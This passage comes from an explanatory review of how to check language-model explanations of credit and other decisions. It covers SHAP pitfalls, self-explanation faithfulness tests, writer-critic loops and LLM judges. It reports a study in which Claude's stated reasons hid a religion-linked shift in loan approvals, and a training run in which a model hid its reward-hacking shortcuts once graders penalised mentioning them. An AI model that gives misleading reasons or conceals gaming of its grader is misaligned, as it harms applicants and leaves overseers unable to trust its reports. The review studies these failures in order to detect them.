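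Having code write out the facts was therefore not enough, because the language model could still change them afterward, as GPT-4o did in the degree-planning system. Like a name or a number, a direction is safest if code puts it straight into the finished text. For example, a template could print "counted in your favor" whenever the SHAP value is negative and leave only the advice to the model. Sign accuracy would then be 100% for those sentences, though the model could still contradict them elsewhere in the letter. (Another option is to have a second model criticize and correct the draft, which a later section covers.)

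The quality of an explanation's writing is a poor guide to its accuracy. In a small test of older models, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, found that explanations of an energy-grid program's actions were nearly always well formed, but correct only about two thirds to four fifths of the time under normal conditions.

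### When the SHAP values mislead

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are informative about the classifier only if the SHAP values describe it properly. If they don't, a narrative can match its SHAP table perfectly and still give the wrong reason for a decision.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show this with a model small enough to check by hand. It has two features, here called A and B, which can each be 0 or 1:

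| A | B | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A person with A = 1 and B = 1 has an output of 1.0. Only a change in A, not B, could alter it.

The SHAP values suggest the opposite. The calculation starts from the average output, 0.75, and adds the features in both possible orders:

| Order | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.75 to 1.00: +0.25 | 1.00 to 1.00: 0 |
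| B first, then A | 1.25 to 1.00: −0.25 | 0.75 to 1.25: +0.50 |
| SHAP value (average) | 0 | +0.25 |

A narrative that called B the main reason and said A had no influence would match these values exactly, but it would lead the person to change B, the one thing that can't help.

The arithmetic is correct. If we know only that B is 1, the expected output does go up, and A's two effects cancel out when SHAP averages them. Létoffé and colleagues consider this a flaw because they think a feature should get zero only if it is irrelevant to the prediction. Someone interested in average contributions could reject that standard, but it is sensible for a refusal letter because the applicant wants to know what would change the decision.

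It is less clear how often this happens with real classifiers. The researchers designed an alternative score that follows their standard, then compared its ranking of features with SHAP's on 11 datasets. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but their figures are more mixed, with an average overlap close to 0 on some datasets and 0.84 out of 1 on another. The comparison shows that the two definitions differ, but it doesn't measure how many people would get bad advice.

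SHAP values can also change from one run to the next, because many programs estimate them from samples. An exact calculation for a classifier with 16 features needs the expected output for each of the 65,536 possible groups of features. These programs instead sample some of the groups and fill in the missing features from a small set of other people's records, often 100.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give an example from the German loan data. In one run, the three main reasons for refusing an applicant were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. In another run, with the same applicant, classifier and prediction, they were savings, checking account and credit history. A lender could write a letter from either run, and both letters could score 100% with no reasons in common.

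This applicant was unusual for the German data, where the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs with the same type of classifier. But on a larger credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the top feature 43% of the time, and a better sampling method reduced this only to 32%. Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation and reporting how much the results vary. Rank accuracy needs particular care because a narrative can lose points for swapping two features that would have changed places in another run.

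Van den Bulck and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using TreeSHAP, which handles classifiers made of decision trees without sampling groups of features. TreeSHAP still has the other limits of SHAP values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists sensitivity to related features as one of them. For example, large loans usually run for longer, so filling in missing features from other people's records can produce combinations that hardly exist, such as a four-year loan of 300 marks. The classifier's output for these combinations then affects the SHAP values.

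Even a SHAP value that describes the classifier well may not describe the world. *cc-Shapley* gives an example in which high values of one feature go with a lower predicted probability of diabetes, although the feature doesn't protect against the disease. A narrative that reports this direction is faithful to the source data, but if it also explains why the feature protects people, it is factually wrong, and sign accuracy won't detect the mistake. The German credit histories carry the same risk. A letter can correctly state that a "critical" history counted in the applicant's favor, but it would be a mistake to advise anyone to acquire one.

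A lender can check some advice without relying on SHAP values. Before a letter recommends a shorter loan, the lender's code can rerun the classifier with 18 months instead of 48 and check whether the decision changes. This test shows only what the classifier would do, not whether the applicant would be more likely to repay. But it would have caught the error in the two-feature example, where changing B does not change the output.

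## Can a template make a model explain its own answer truthfully?

The loan letters in the last section described a classifier's decision, so a checker could compare them with the classifier's SHAP values. If a lender asks a language model for both the decision and the reasons, the reasons are a self-explanation, and the checker has no SHAP values to compare them with. The application shows that the applicant asked for a 48-month loan, but not whether the length of the loan affected the model's decision.

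A template doesn't supply this missing information. It can make the model discuss debts, income and credit history in every letter, but the model can fill those slots with true facts and sensible reasons even when something else decided the answer.

### A complete template that hides the deciding cue

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer. In one test, they gave it two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one version and approved the other. The rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither response gave religion as a reason.

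Suppose a credit officer had written a template for these decisions. Claude might have filled it in like this (the figures and wording are invented):

| Slot | Rejected version | Approved version |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 43% | 43% |
| Strengths | Steady job, no missed payments | Steady job, no missed payments |
| Assessment | Debts are too high for another loan | Debts are high, but the payment record makes up for it |

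Both columns match the file and apply a criterion that credit officers use. An expert reviewing either letter alone would probably approve it. The problem is visible only when the two are compared, and a real applicant receives only one.

An extra slot for "other factors that influenced this decision" wouldn't solve the problem, because Claude would fill it with another self-explanation. In the fairness study, Claude sometimes added that race and gender had played no role, which was true because the classifier never received them. A model that reads the whole application and makes the decision itself could write the same sentence even if race or gender had affected its decision.

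A single pair of responses is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore compared 2,500 pairs. If the sentence had no effect, random variation should change decisions from rejection to approval about as often as the reverse. Instead, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (about 92 extra approvals). It mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. That figure may overstate how often Claude acknowledged religion's influence, because the researchers also counted statements that religion was *not* a factor.

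### Changing the input

Those paired applications are an example of a changed-input test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the general form: add one factor to the prompt, then check whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the factor. There are four possible results:

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation leaves it out |
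|---|---|---|
| **Decision changes** | The stated reason had an effect | The explanation hides a reason |
| **Decision stays the same** | The stated reason may have had no effect | The explanation is consistent with the test |

The bottom-left result is ambiguous because a factor can count against an applicant without being enough to change the decision.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can omit an influence on its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such influences. One language model reads some of the cases and suggests factors that might sway a decision, and the system then adds or removes each factor. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found unmentioned effects of gender and race, and also of factors that earlier studies had not looked for, such as an applicant's Spanish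 skills. In hiring, these effects were between about 3 and 5 percentage points. Where the researchers report no hidden effect for a given model and factor, the reason in most cases is that the model cited the factor too often for it to count as hidden.

Rastogi (2026) tested stated reasons more directly in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Models often reject an option because its description lacks some fact, so Rastogi supplied the fact and asked again. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the film whose director died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. An irrelevant sentence of similar length left the choice unchanged.

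The stated reason evidently affected the answer in this case, but it was a poor reason because the question asked about two films other than *The Hole in the Wall*. A truthful self-explanation is useful because it can reveal bad reasoning.

The results were mixed. In 387 cases with three small open models, when only one of the two sentences changed the model's choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But this difference was not statistically clear with three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to one the model hadn't mentioned. Some choices may therefore change because of where an edit is, regardless of its content.

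Rastogi's pilot test also found that in about 32% of specific rejections, the model listed a fact as missing when it was in the profile. A lender can catch this error without rerunning the model, by checking the letter against the application. If a letter gives missing proof of income as the reason and the proof is in the file, the stated reason is wrong, whatever the real reason was.

A template can also ask for a claim that is easy to test, such as "We would have approved the loan if CHANGE." The lender can make the change and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are much better at naming changes that alter their answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success. Naming such a change is useful to an applicant but doesn't establish why the model refused the loan. Claude could correctly predict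 that lower debts would lead to approval, even if adding a sentence about religion would also have led to approval.

### Predicting the next answer

An explanation should also help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Someone who reads that debts of 43% of income were too high should expect the model to reject the same applicant with debts of 50%. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim discussed it in 2017, and Chen and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024.

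Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) tested this question with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes/no general-knowledge question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question. They predicted how GPT-4 would answer the altered version, then read its explanation of the original answer and predicted again. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

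With 700 predictions in each round, the gain is about 14 correct answers. If the two rounds were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Random guessing would average 50% accuracy. The rise in confidence is much larger, but no group saw the questions a second time without an explanation, so some of the rise may come from seeing the same question twice.

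The results depended on how the researchers had altered the question:

| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
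| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers only 100 questions, so the order of the gains may be due to chance. When a question reversed an assumption, participants did worse than a coin toss, and the explanations barely helped.

The participants' comments are more informative about when an explanation helps. Participants did best when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question, and struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation didn't cover. One explanation said that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", which didn't help a participant once the conditions had changed. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

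These comments suggest that a template should ask for a rule and not just a story. A lender can apply "Debts above 40% of income lead to refusal unless the applicant has savings" to another case and test whether the model follows it, but can't test "Your debts were a concern" in the same way. Hong and Roth did not compare templates, however, so the benefit of asking for a rule is still a guess.

Hong and Roth also had two LLM judges make the predictions, and the judges gained far more from the explanations than people did. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. Explanations that GPT-4 and the other models wrote after answering helped about as much as those they wrote beforehand as step-by-step reasoning. The weaker judge gained most when the researchers replaced a key term or reversed an assumption, while the stronger judge gained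 most consistently when they changed quantity words. Explanations also made both judges less likely to repeat the model's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

These gains don't show that people would benefit as much. The judges could decline to guess, and if the researchers counted this as a wrong answer, the judges could have improved just by guessing more often. Also, on questions with two possible answers, the LLM judge matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time.

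### The best evidence for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger prediction test with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made yes/no decisions about cases from seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models predicted its decisions on similar cases, with and without seeing its explanation. The similar cases mostly came from real records that differed in no more than two features, so they were more realistic than questions with random words inserted.

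The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations have corrected 6 of every 20 wrong predictions, so the NSG is 30%. For the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%. (By the same formula, Hong and Roth's human participants had an NSG of about 5%, though with an older model and different questions.)

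A plausible explanation could improve predictions without revealing anything about the model's own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations improved predictions more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. This is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside model lacks. It also goes against the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection because models have no access to the processes behind their answers.

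But self-explanations have only a small advantage over explanations written by other models. In the GPT-5 family, self-explanations had an NSG of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the other models' explanations. Across the five families, explanations by other models provided 88–95% of the benefit. Another capable model could therefore have written most of the information that helps a reader predict the model, using the question and the answer.

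Some explanations also made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6–9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

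Random variation in a model's answers accounts for some failed predictions, but not most. For Gemma 3 27B, perfectly predicting the model's usual answers would have given an NSG of 91%, while its explanations gave 35%.

The positive result from Mayne and colleagues is compatible with the hidden effect of religion. Religion shifted approvals by less than four percentage points, so someone who ignored it would still predict nearly all of Claude's decisions as well as before. An average over many cases is a poor way to find discrimination against a few people. Changed-input tests can find it, but only if someone thinks to change the right input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

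### Mapping the model's reasons

Changing one factor at a time can miss the way factors work together. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used many small changes to build a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their graph runs from the concepts a model finds in a text to its final answer. For a model that sorts patients' descriptions into migraine, sinusitis and influenza, the method works as follows:

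1. The model diagnoses every patient. The researchers use these answers in place of the correct ones, because they want to explain the model and not the diseases.
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the three groups, such as headache or sensitivity to light. It then marks which diagnoses each concept supports in each text.
3. The model rewrites the texts in chains of small changes. For example, it might turn "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" into "I feel a strong headache since this morning." A rewrite counts only if it changes the intended concept and no more than one or two others. Each accepted rewrite is the starting point for the next.
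4. A causal discovery algorithm looks for patterns in all the marked texts and draws the arrows.

The chains are meant to provide unusual combinations. If nearly every migraine patient in the original texts mentions both headache and light, the algorithm can't determine which of them the model relies on.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tried this with three models, on diagnosis, film reviews and a task in which the model judges other text. For each part of the graph, the concepts with arrows pointing to it predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. The models used similar concepts on artificial texts, but on natural ones each model used its own shortcuts. An explanation template based on one model may therefore fit another badly.

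There is no known correct graph to compare these graphs with. The model under study also proposes the concepts, marks them and rewrites the texts, so the graph still depends partly on the model's account of itself. If the model never proposes religion as a concept, religion can't appear in the graph.

A domain expert could help by adding to the list of concepts. A credit officer, for example, knows which details in an application shouldn't matter but might, such as a postcode or an employer's name. Code could then fill in a template with the test results, so the model would no longer have to supply its own reasons. These results describe the model's general behavior, though, so the lender would still have to rerun the individual case to find out what decided it.

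### When training shapes the text

Experts who dislike what a model writes about its reasons may want to penalize it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did this by accident. During training, models sometimes learn shortcuts that satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task properly. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

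Words about such shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

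The Google result came from training, which changes the model itself through many rewards and penalties. A template changes only the text the model receives, so the result is not evidence that a template teaches a model to hide its reasons. Even in training, the damage may not always be large. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a similar accident at OpenAI, which concluded that its own models were unlikely to have changed substantially.

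Improving an explanation does not necessarily improve the decision behind it. If a credit officer finds religion mentioned in a letter and adds "Do not mention religion" to the prompt, the letters will look better. But there is no reason to expect the difference in approvals to disappear, and the lender will have lost one of the few signs of it. The officer should instead remove the sentence that mentions religion from the application and see whether the decision changes.

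The risk applies to a lender that later trains a model on experts' ratings of the model's explanations. Leaving the reasoning out of the ratings may not be enough to avoid it. In the small experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalizing a model when its final output admitted a form of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead trains models to write explanations from which a second model can predict their answers to altered questions. Under that rule, an explanation that sounds right to an expert would not be rewarded unless it also matched the model's answers to those questions.

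## Can automatic checks stand in for the expert?

A credit officer who spent three minutes comparing each letter with its source data would need 50 hours to check 1,000 letters. Much of this comparison is mechanical, so researchers have tried to automate it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) goes further by using language models to correct the errors as well as count them.

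### A loop of writing and checking

Their system uses rank, sign and value accuracy, the scores that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed. It works as follows:

1. A language model, the writer, explains a prediction from a table of SHAP values, covering the four most important features.
2. A second copy of the model, the reader, sees the narrative but not the SHAP values. It records the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each feature.
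3. Ordinary code compares these records with the SHAP table and lists every mismatch.
4. A critic looks up the correct entries and tells the writer what to change.
5. The writer revises the text, and the process returns to step 2. It ends when the code finds no mismatch or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

One of the researchers' examples explains whether a student will pass an exam. The narrative got the direction of weekend drinking wrong. Here is how the loop handles that error (the sentences are invented):

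| Step | Weekend drinking |
|---|---|
| SHAP table | Negative: lowers the predicted chance of passing |
| Writer's draft | "Weekend drinking improved the student's chances." |
| Reader's record | Sign: +1 |
| Code | +1 doesn't match −1, so there is a sign error |
| Critic | Change the influence from positive to negative |
| Writer's revision | "Weekend drinking reduced the student's chances." |
| Reader's new record | Sign: −1, which matches |

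The same draft also listed the student as going out five times instead of four and swapped the ranks of two features. The loop would continue until the code found no mismatch in these details either.

He and Martens tried several versions. The simplest has no critic, and the writer is told only that a feature's sign, rank or value is wrong. In another, code writes the critic's instructions from fixed rules. In a third, a language model condenses those instructions. They also tested an extra critic for coherence, which suggests smoother transitions and a better sentence order.

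### What five models achieved

The researchers used 100 predictions from five datasets, on students, football awards, German loans, diabetes and strokes. An older DeepSeek model wrote the first drafts. It did so four times, and the researchers kept the worst set to leave more room for improvement. The table gives the number of narratives in which the check still found an error after two revisions:

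| Language model | No critic | Critic, condensed by a model | Critic, code only | Condensed critic plus coherence critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 |

Claude had found errors in 30 of the first drafts, so its best result is a 90% reduction. (He and Martens call this three rounds, counting the original draft as one.) Its sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%. The improvement in sign accuracy matters because wrong signs often come from a model's prior associations, which a better prompt doesn't always overcome. For example, one draft presented a lack of family support as a disadvantage when the classifier treated it as an advantage.

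Claude and GPT-5 didn't need the critic, probably because they could find the right entry in the SHAP table, which was still in the prompt. DeepSeek often couldn't. Without a critic, 10 of its 14 remaining failures came from feedback that didn't include the correct answer. A code-only critic worked about as well as one with a language model added, leaving 42 flagged narratives across the five models compared with 44. Code is also cheaper and can't garble the instructions, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step.

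The coherence critic undid most of the benefit. Rank accuracy fell for four of the five models, with Mistral's dropping from 90% to 75%. Mistral's also fell by one point in the version with no critic. The coherence critic tended to group favorable factors together, which broke the order of importance. In one loan narrative, it suggested moving a sentence about other installment plans, an unfavorable factor, after all the favorable ones.

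Some of these new errors may not matter to an applicant. The reader usually assumes that sentences appear in order of importance, so a well-organized letter that discusses the good points first can score lower without saying anything false. Claude's sign accuracy still improved with the coherence critic, from 95.7% to 98.0%. The credit officer should decide whether the order follows the SHAP values or the applicant's convenience, but the loop enforces one of these choices.

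### When the reader is wrong

The loop depends on step 2, but the models used for it gave different results for the same texts. He and Martens had each model read the 100 first drafts five times, at the setting that should make its output vary least. The measured rank accuracy was 90.5% every time with Claude, between 84.7% and 87.5% with Llama, and between 90.5% and 92.2% with DeepSeek. These differences are as large as some of the improvements the loop is supposed to measure.

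Vague wording caused much of the trouble. One football narrative gave its four factors in the right order but described the second as having "slightly" improved the team's chances and the third as a "minor" boost, which makes it hard to tell which was larger. Without a critic, Claude solved the problem by calling them the second and third most important factors. With a critic, it was told to move sentences and change nothing else, so it kept the vague wording. This partly explains why Claude scored better without a critic.

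The researchers also let all five models read each narrative and vote. This reduced the number of flagged narratives in most versions, leaving only one for Claude without a critic. But it made DeepSeek's results worse in four of the five versions. DeepSeek had correctly read 13 of the 18 narratives that the vote got wrong, but most of the other models had misread them. Voting also tripled the cost for Claude, from about 2 to 6 euro cents per narrative.

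More rounds didn't help much either. After nine revisions with the code-only critic, 27 of the five models' 500 narratives were still flagged. He and Martens read those 27 and judged 23 to be false alarms. At that point, a reviewer who saw only flagged narratives would have spent most of the time on ones that were fine.

Missed errors are more dangerous than false alarms, but the researchers did not look for them, because someone would have had to read every narrative that passed. They relied on an earlier validation in which the reader had missed none. But a loop stops the first time the reader finds no errors, so an error that remains in the text can get through at any check. Suppose the reader misses a certain error 5% of the time and the writer never fixes it. If the readings are independent, the error has a 14% chance of passing within three checks and a 40% chance within ten.

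The scoring also has a loophole. It doesn't count a missing value as an error, so a writer told that its number is wrong can pass by replacing "five times" with "often".

These problems are hard to see in the final scores because the same reader runs the loop and grades the result. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) acknowledge a similar problem with their résumé-rewriting system. One defense looks for cloud services that weren't in the original résumé and restores the old text if it finds any. Their test for such errors used the same code, so it was bound to find none. A lender that wants to know how well its loop works needs a separate check, ideally a person reading a random sample.

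### Testing the reasons on the classifier

Even a perfect reader would compare the letter only with the SHAP table. In the two-feature example from Létoffé and colleagues, a letter naming B as the main reason would pass every round, although changing B couldn't alter the decision.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that can catch this kind of error. It splits a draft into claims and derives a prediction from each one. It then changes the input, reruns the model being explained and checks whether the prediction holds. For example, a draft about a computer game said that a program had made a stone pickaxe to get iron. If the program still makes the pickaxe after the system removes the iron from the game, the claim is wrong. The system deletes or rewrites claims that fail, keeps those that pass, and either expresses uncertainty about the rest or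 leaves them out.

The researchers tested the method on 41 questions about three game-playing programs with different goals. They scored each explanation by having a language model use it to predict what the program would do in five altered situations, then running the program to check the predictions. With the claim tests, 46% of the predictions were correct. The best alternative, a plain display of the technical output, reached 20%. Asking the language model to reflect on its own draft gave 18%, about the same as no checking, so the gain came from running the program rather than from rereading the draft.

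The test favors the system somewhat, because both the claim checks and the scoring work by editing the game. The system performed only "competitively" on three ordinary datasets of the kind a lender would use. Kim and colleagues argue that these datasets make poor tests, since a language model can often guess the outcome without learning anything about the classifier. The benefit for a lender is therefore plausible but unproven, but the tests take few resources to run and don't depend on SHAP values being right.

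### Writing the criteria once

A letter could pass all these checks and still dwell on facts that a credit officer would ignore. Havaldar and colleagues designed T-FIX to measure automatically whether an explanation focuses on what an expert would consider relevant. The current version covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. Ten experts settled the criteria for each task in advance, and a language model applies them to every new explanation.

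OpenAI's model o3 searched the literature and drafted the criteria, and the experts then removed, added and revised items. They left about 90% of the draft unchanged, which may mean that the draft was good or that the experts overlooked what it left out.

One criterion for sepsis states that age over 65 increases the risk. Another concerns a checklist called SIRS, which requires at least two abnormal signs, such as a fever and a fast heart rate. To score an explanation, the language model:

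1. splits it into single claims and merges repetitions
2. rejects claims that the patient's data doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction
3. groups the remaining claims by criterion
4. labels each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0)

Each claim gets the score of its best group, and rejected claims get 0. The result is the average over all *n* claims:

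$$\text{T-FIX score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k}\, \text{match}(i,k)$$

Here *k* stands for any criterion to which claim *i* relates. This invented explanation shows the calculation:

| Claim | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature is 102°F | With the heart rate, fully meets the SIRS criterion | 1 |
| Heart rate is high | With the temperature, fully meets the SIRS criterion | 1 |
| Patient is 37 | Doesn't match the age criterion | 0 |
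| Patient looks distressed | Not in the data, so rejected | 0 |

The score is 0.50. Deleting the last two claims would raise it to 1.00, which seems fair. But the average covers only the claims in the text, so an explanation that left out a dangerous blood test result would also score 1.00 if the claims it did include were relevant. A lender would need a separate check for omissions.

Havaldar and colleagues scored explanations by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. These are the ranges when the prompt simply asked for an answer and a short explanation. The last column shows how accurate human annotators found the final labels:

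| Task | T-FIX scores | Accuracy of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter in the universe | 0.74–0.90 | 98% |
| Supernovae | 0.63–0.89 | 90% |
| Politeness | 0.83–0.89 | 91% |
| Emotion | 0.87–0.92 | 94% |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.54–0.76 | 90% |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.32–0.68 | 96% |
| Sepsis | 0.36–0.56 | 89% |

Medicine was clearly the hardest field. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or self-questioning didn't reliably help. The scores weren't consistently related to whether the model's answer was right, so a high score is no evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

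The annotators were the project's own doctoral students, whom the experts had trained. They reviewed the pipeline's labels instead of scoring the claims from scratch. Their ratings put the labels' accuracy at 92% across all tasks, counting borderline labels as half correct. They agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.41. The experts looked at 10 to 20 examples per task and "largely agreed" with the labels, but the researchers give no figure for that agreement.

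Rankings can also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5-mini ranked GPT-5.2's explanations of gallbladder surgery last among the six models, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked them first. Havaldar and colleagues describe the rankings as largely consistent, which is true of some tasks but doesn't help someone choosing a model to explain gallbladder surgery.

### Why the experts are still needed

T-FIX saves experts from reading every explanation, but they first have to help refine its scoring. An early version scored each claim separately, and the experts objected that a fever alone doesn't meet the SIRS checklist, so the researchers added the grouping step. The experts also found a scale with steps of 0.1 too fine, since nobody could say how a 0.4 differed from a 0.6. The medical prompts needed extra rounds of correction before the experts and the model agreed.

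Some mistakes remained even then. The judge gave full marks to a claim that the word "we" showed solidarity, but the psychologists saw that "we" referred to an institution. It also accepted fading light at all wavelengths as good evidence for one type of supernova, although many short-lived events fade this way. The cardiac experts found a problem in the criteria themselves, which treated 30 as an "advanced age", so even a judge that applied this rule perfectly would repeat the error in every score.

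Experts therefore have to return whenever the task, the guidelines or the kind of explanation changes. A bank that starts lending to farmers, for example, can't assume that its criteria for salaried applicants still apply. Automatic checks reduce the expert's work per letter, but a mistake in a criterion now affects thousands of letters instead of one.

### Judges that passed failed answers

T-FIX gives its judge a series of narrow questions. *CLEXEVAL* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a judge grades a whole medical answer. Two language models diagnosed 40 rare cases, each in five versions containing different amounts of information. Two physicians and two senior interns scored the answers on seven measures, including diagnostic accuracy, use of evidence and clear communication.

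The researchers collected 142 answers that the panel had given 0.25 or less out of 1 on at least one measure. They showed these to four LLM judges, along with the case, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as a pass:

| Judge | Failed answers it passed |
|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 of 138 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 of 142 (89%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 80 of 141 (57%) |
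| GPT-4o mini | 68 of 142 (48%) |

Two judges gave no valid score for some answers. In one case, a baby had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but the model's final answer put it in the small intestine. The experts gave the diagnosis 0, but the LLM judges gave it full marks, even though their prompt included the right answer.

Ajmal M. and colleagues describe the 142 answers as clinically incorrect, but some had the right diagnosis and failed on another measure. GPT-4o mini passed only 15.5% of the answers with a wrong diagnosis, but 97% of those that failed for not properly considering alternative diagnoses. Checking a diagnosis against the correct one is fairly simple matching, while judging whether a physician would have considered other diseases takes medical knowledge, and a neat list of alternatives can look convincing.

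The test contained no good answers, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored perfectly. We can't tell from it how often these judges reject sound explanations. All four judges are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can learn little from their scores about the best current models.

### Are newer judges good enough?

Stronger models judge more like experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several language models scored 72 research ideas on six measures. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts', about the same as the 0.57 between experts. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of 0.43. The exception was soundness, probably the most important measure for explanations, where GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

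A judge can also have high agreement with human labels and still be useless. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared an LLM judge with the researchers' own labels on 105 responses by recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They agreed on whether a response was faithful in 102 cases (97%). But the judge had called every response faithful, so it missed all three that contained inaccuracies, and its kappa was 0. This happens more easily as the model writing the responses improves, because a judge that always approves will then nearly always be right.

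Language models seem to grade more like experts when asked narrower questions. *LP-Eval* (2026) had three models grade short statements of legal principles. Two gave every statement top marks. The third model's agreement with the experts rose from 0.85 when it gave one overall grade to above 0.90 when it worked through the scoring rules step by step.

Judges, like the voting readers, can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the scoring rules on which five judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their ratings came no closer to the experts'.

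Experts sometimes disagree, which leaves an automatic check no single view to match. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded Thai bar-exam essays. Where the marking rules didn't say how to treat the candidate's reasoning, two examiners read them one way and the third another. Of 26 language models, 22 gave grades in or near the range of those two examiners' grades. A lender that picks the model that agrees best with its credit officers may therefore adopt the majority's reading without learning that the officers disagreed.

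### Dividing the work

The best check for an error depends on what someone has to know to recognize it:

| Error in a letter | Best check |
|---|---|
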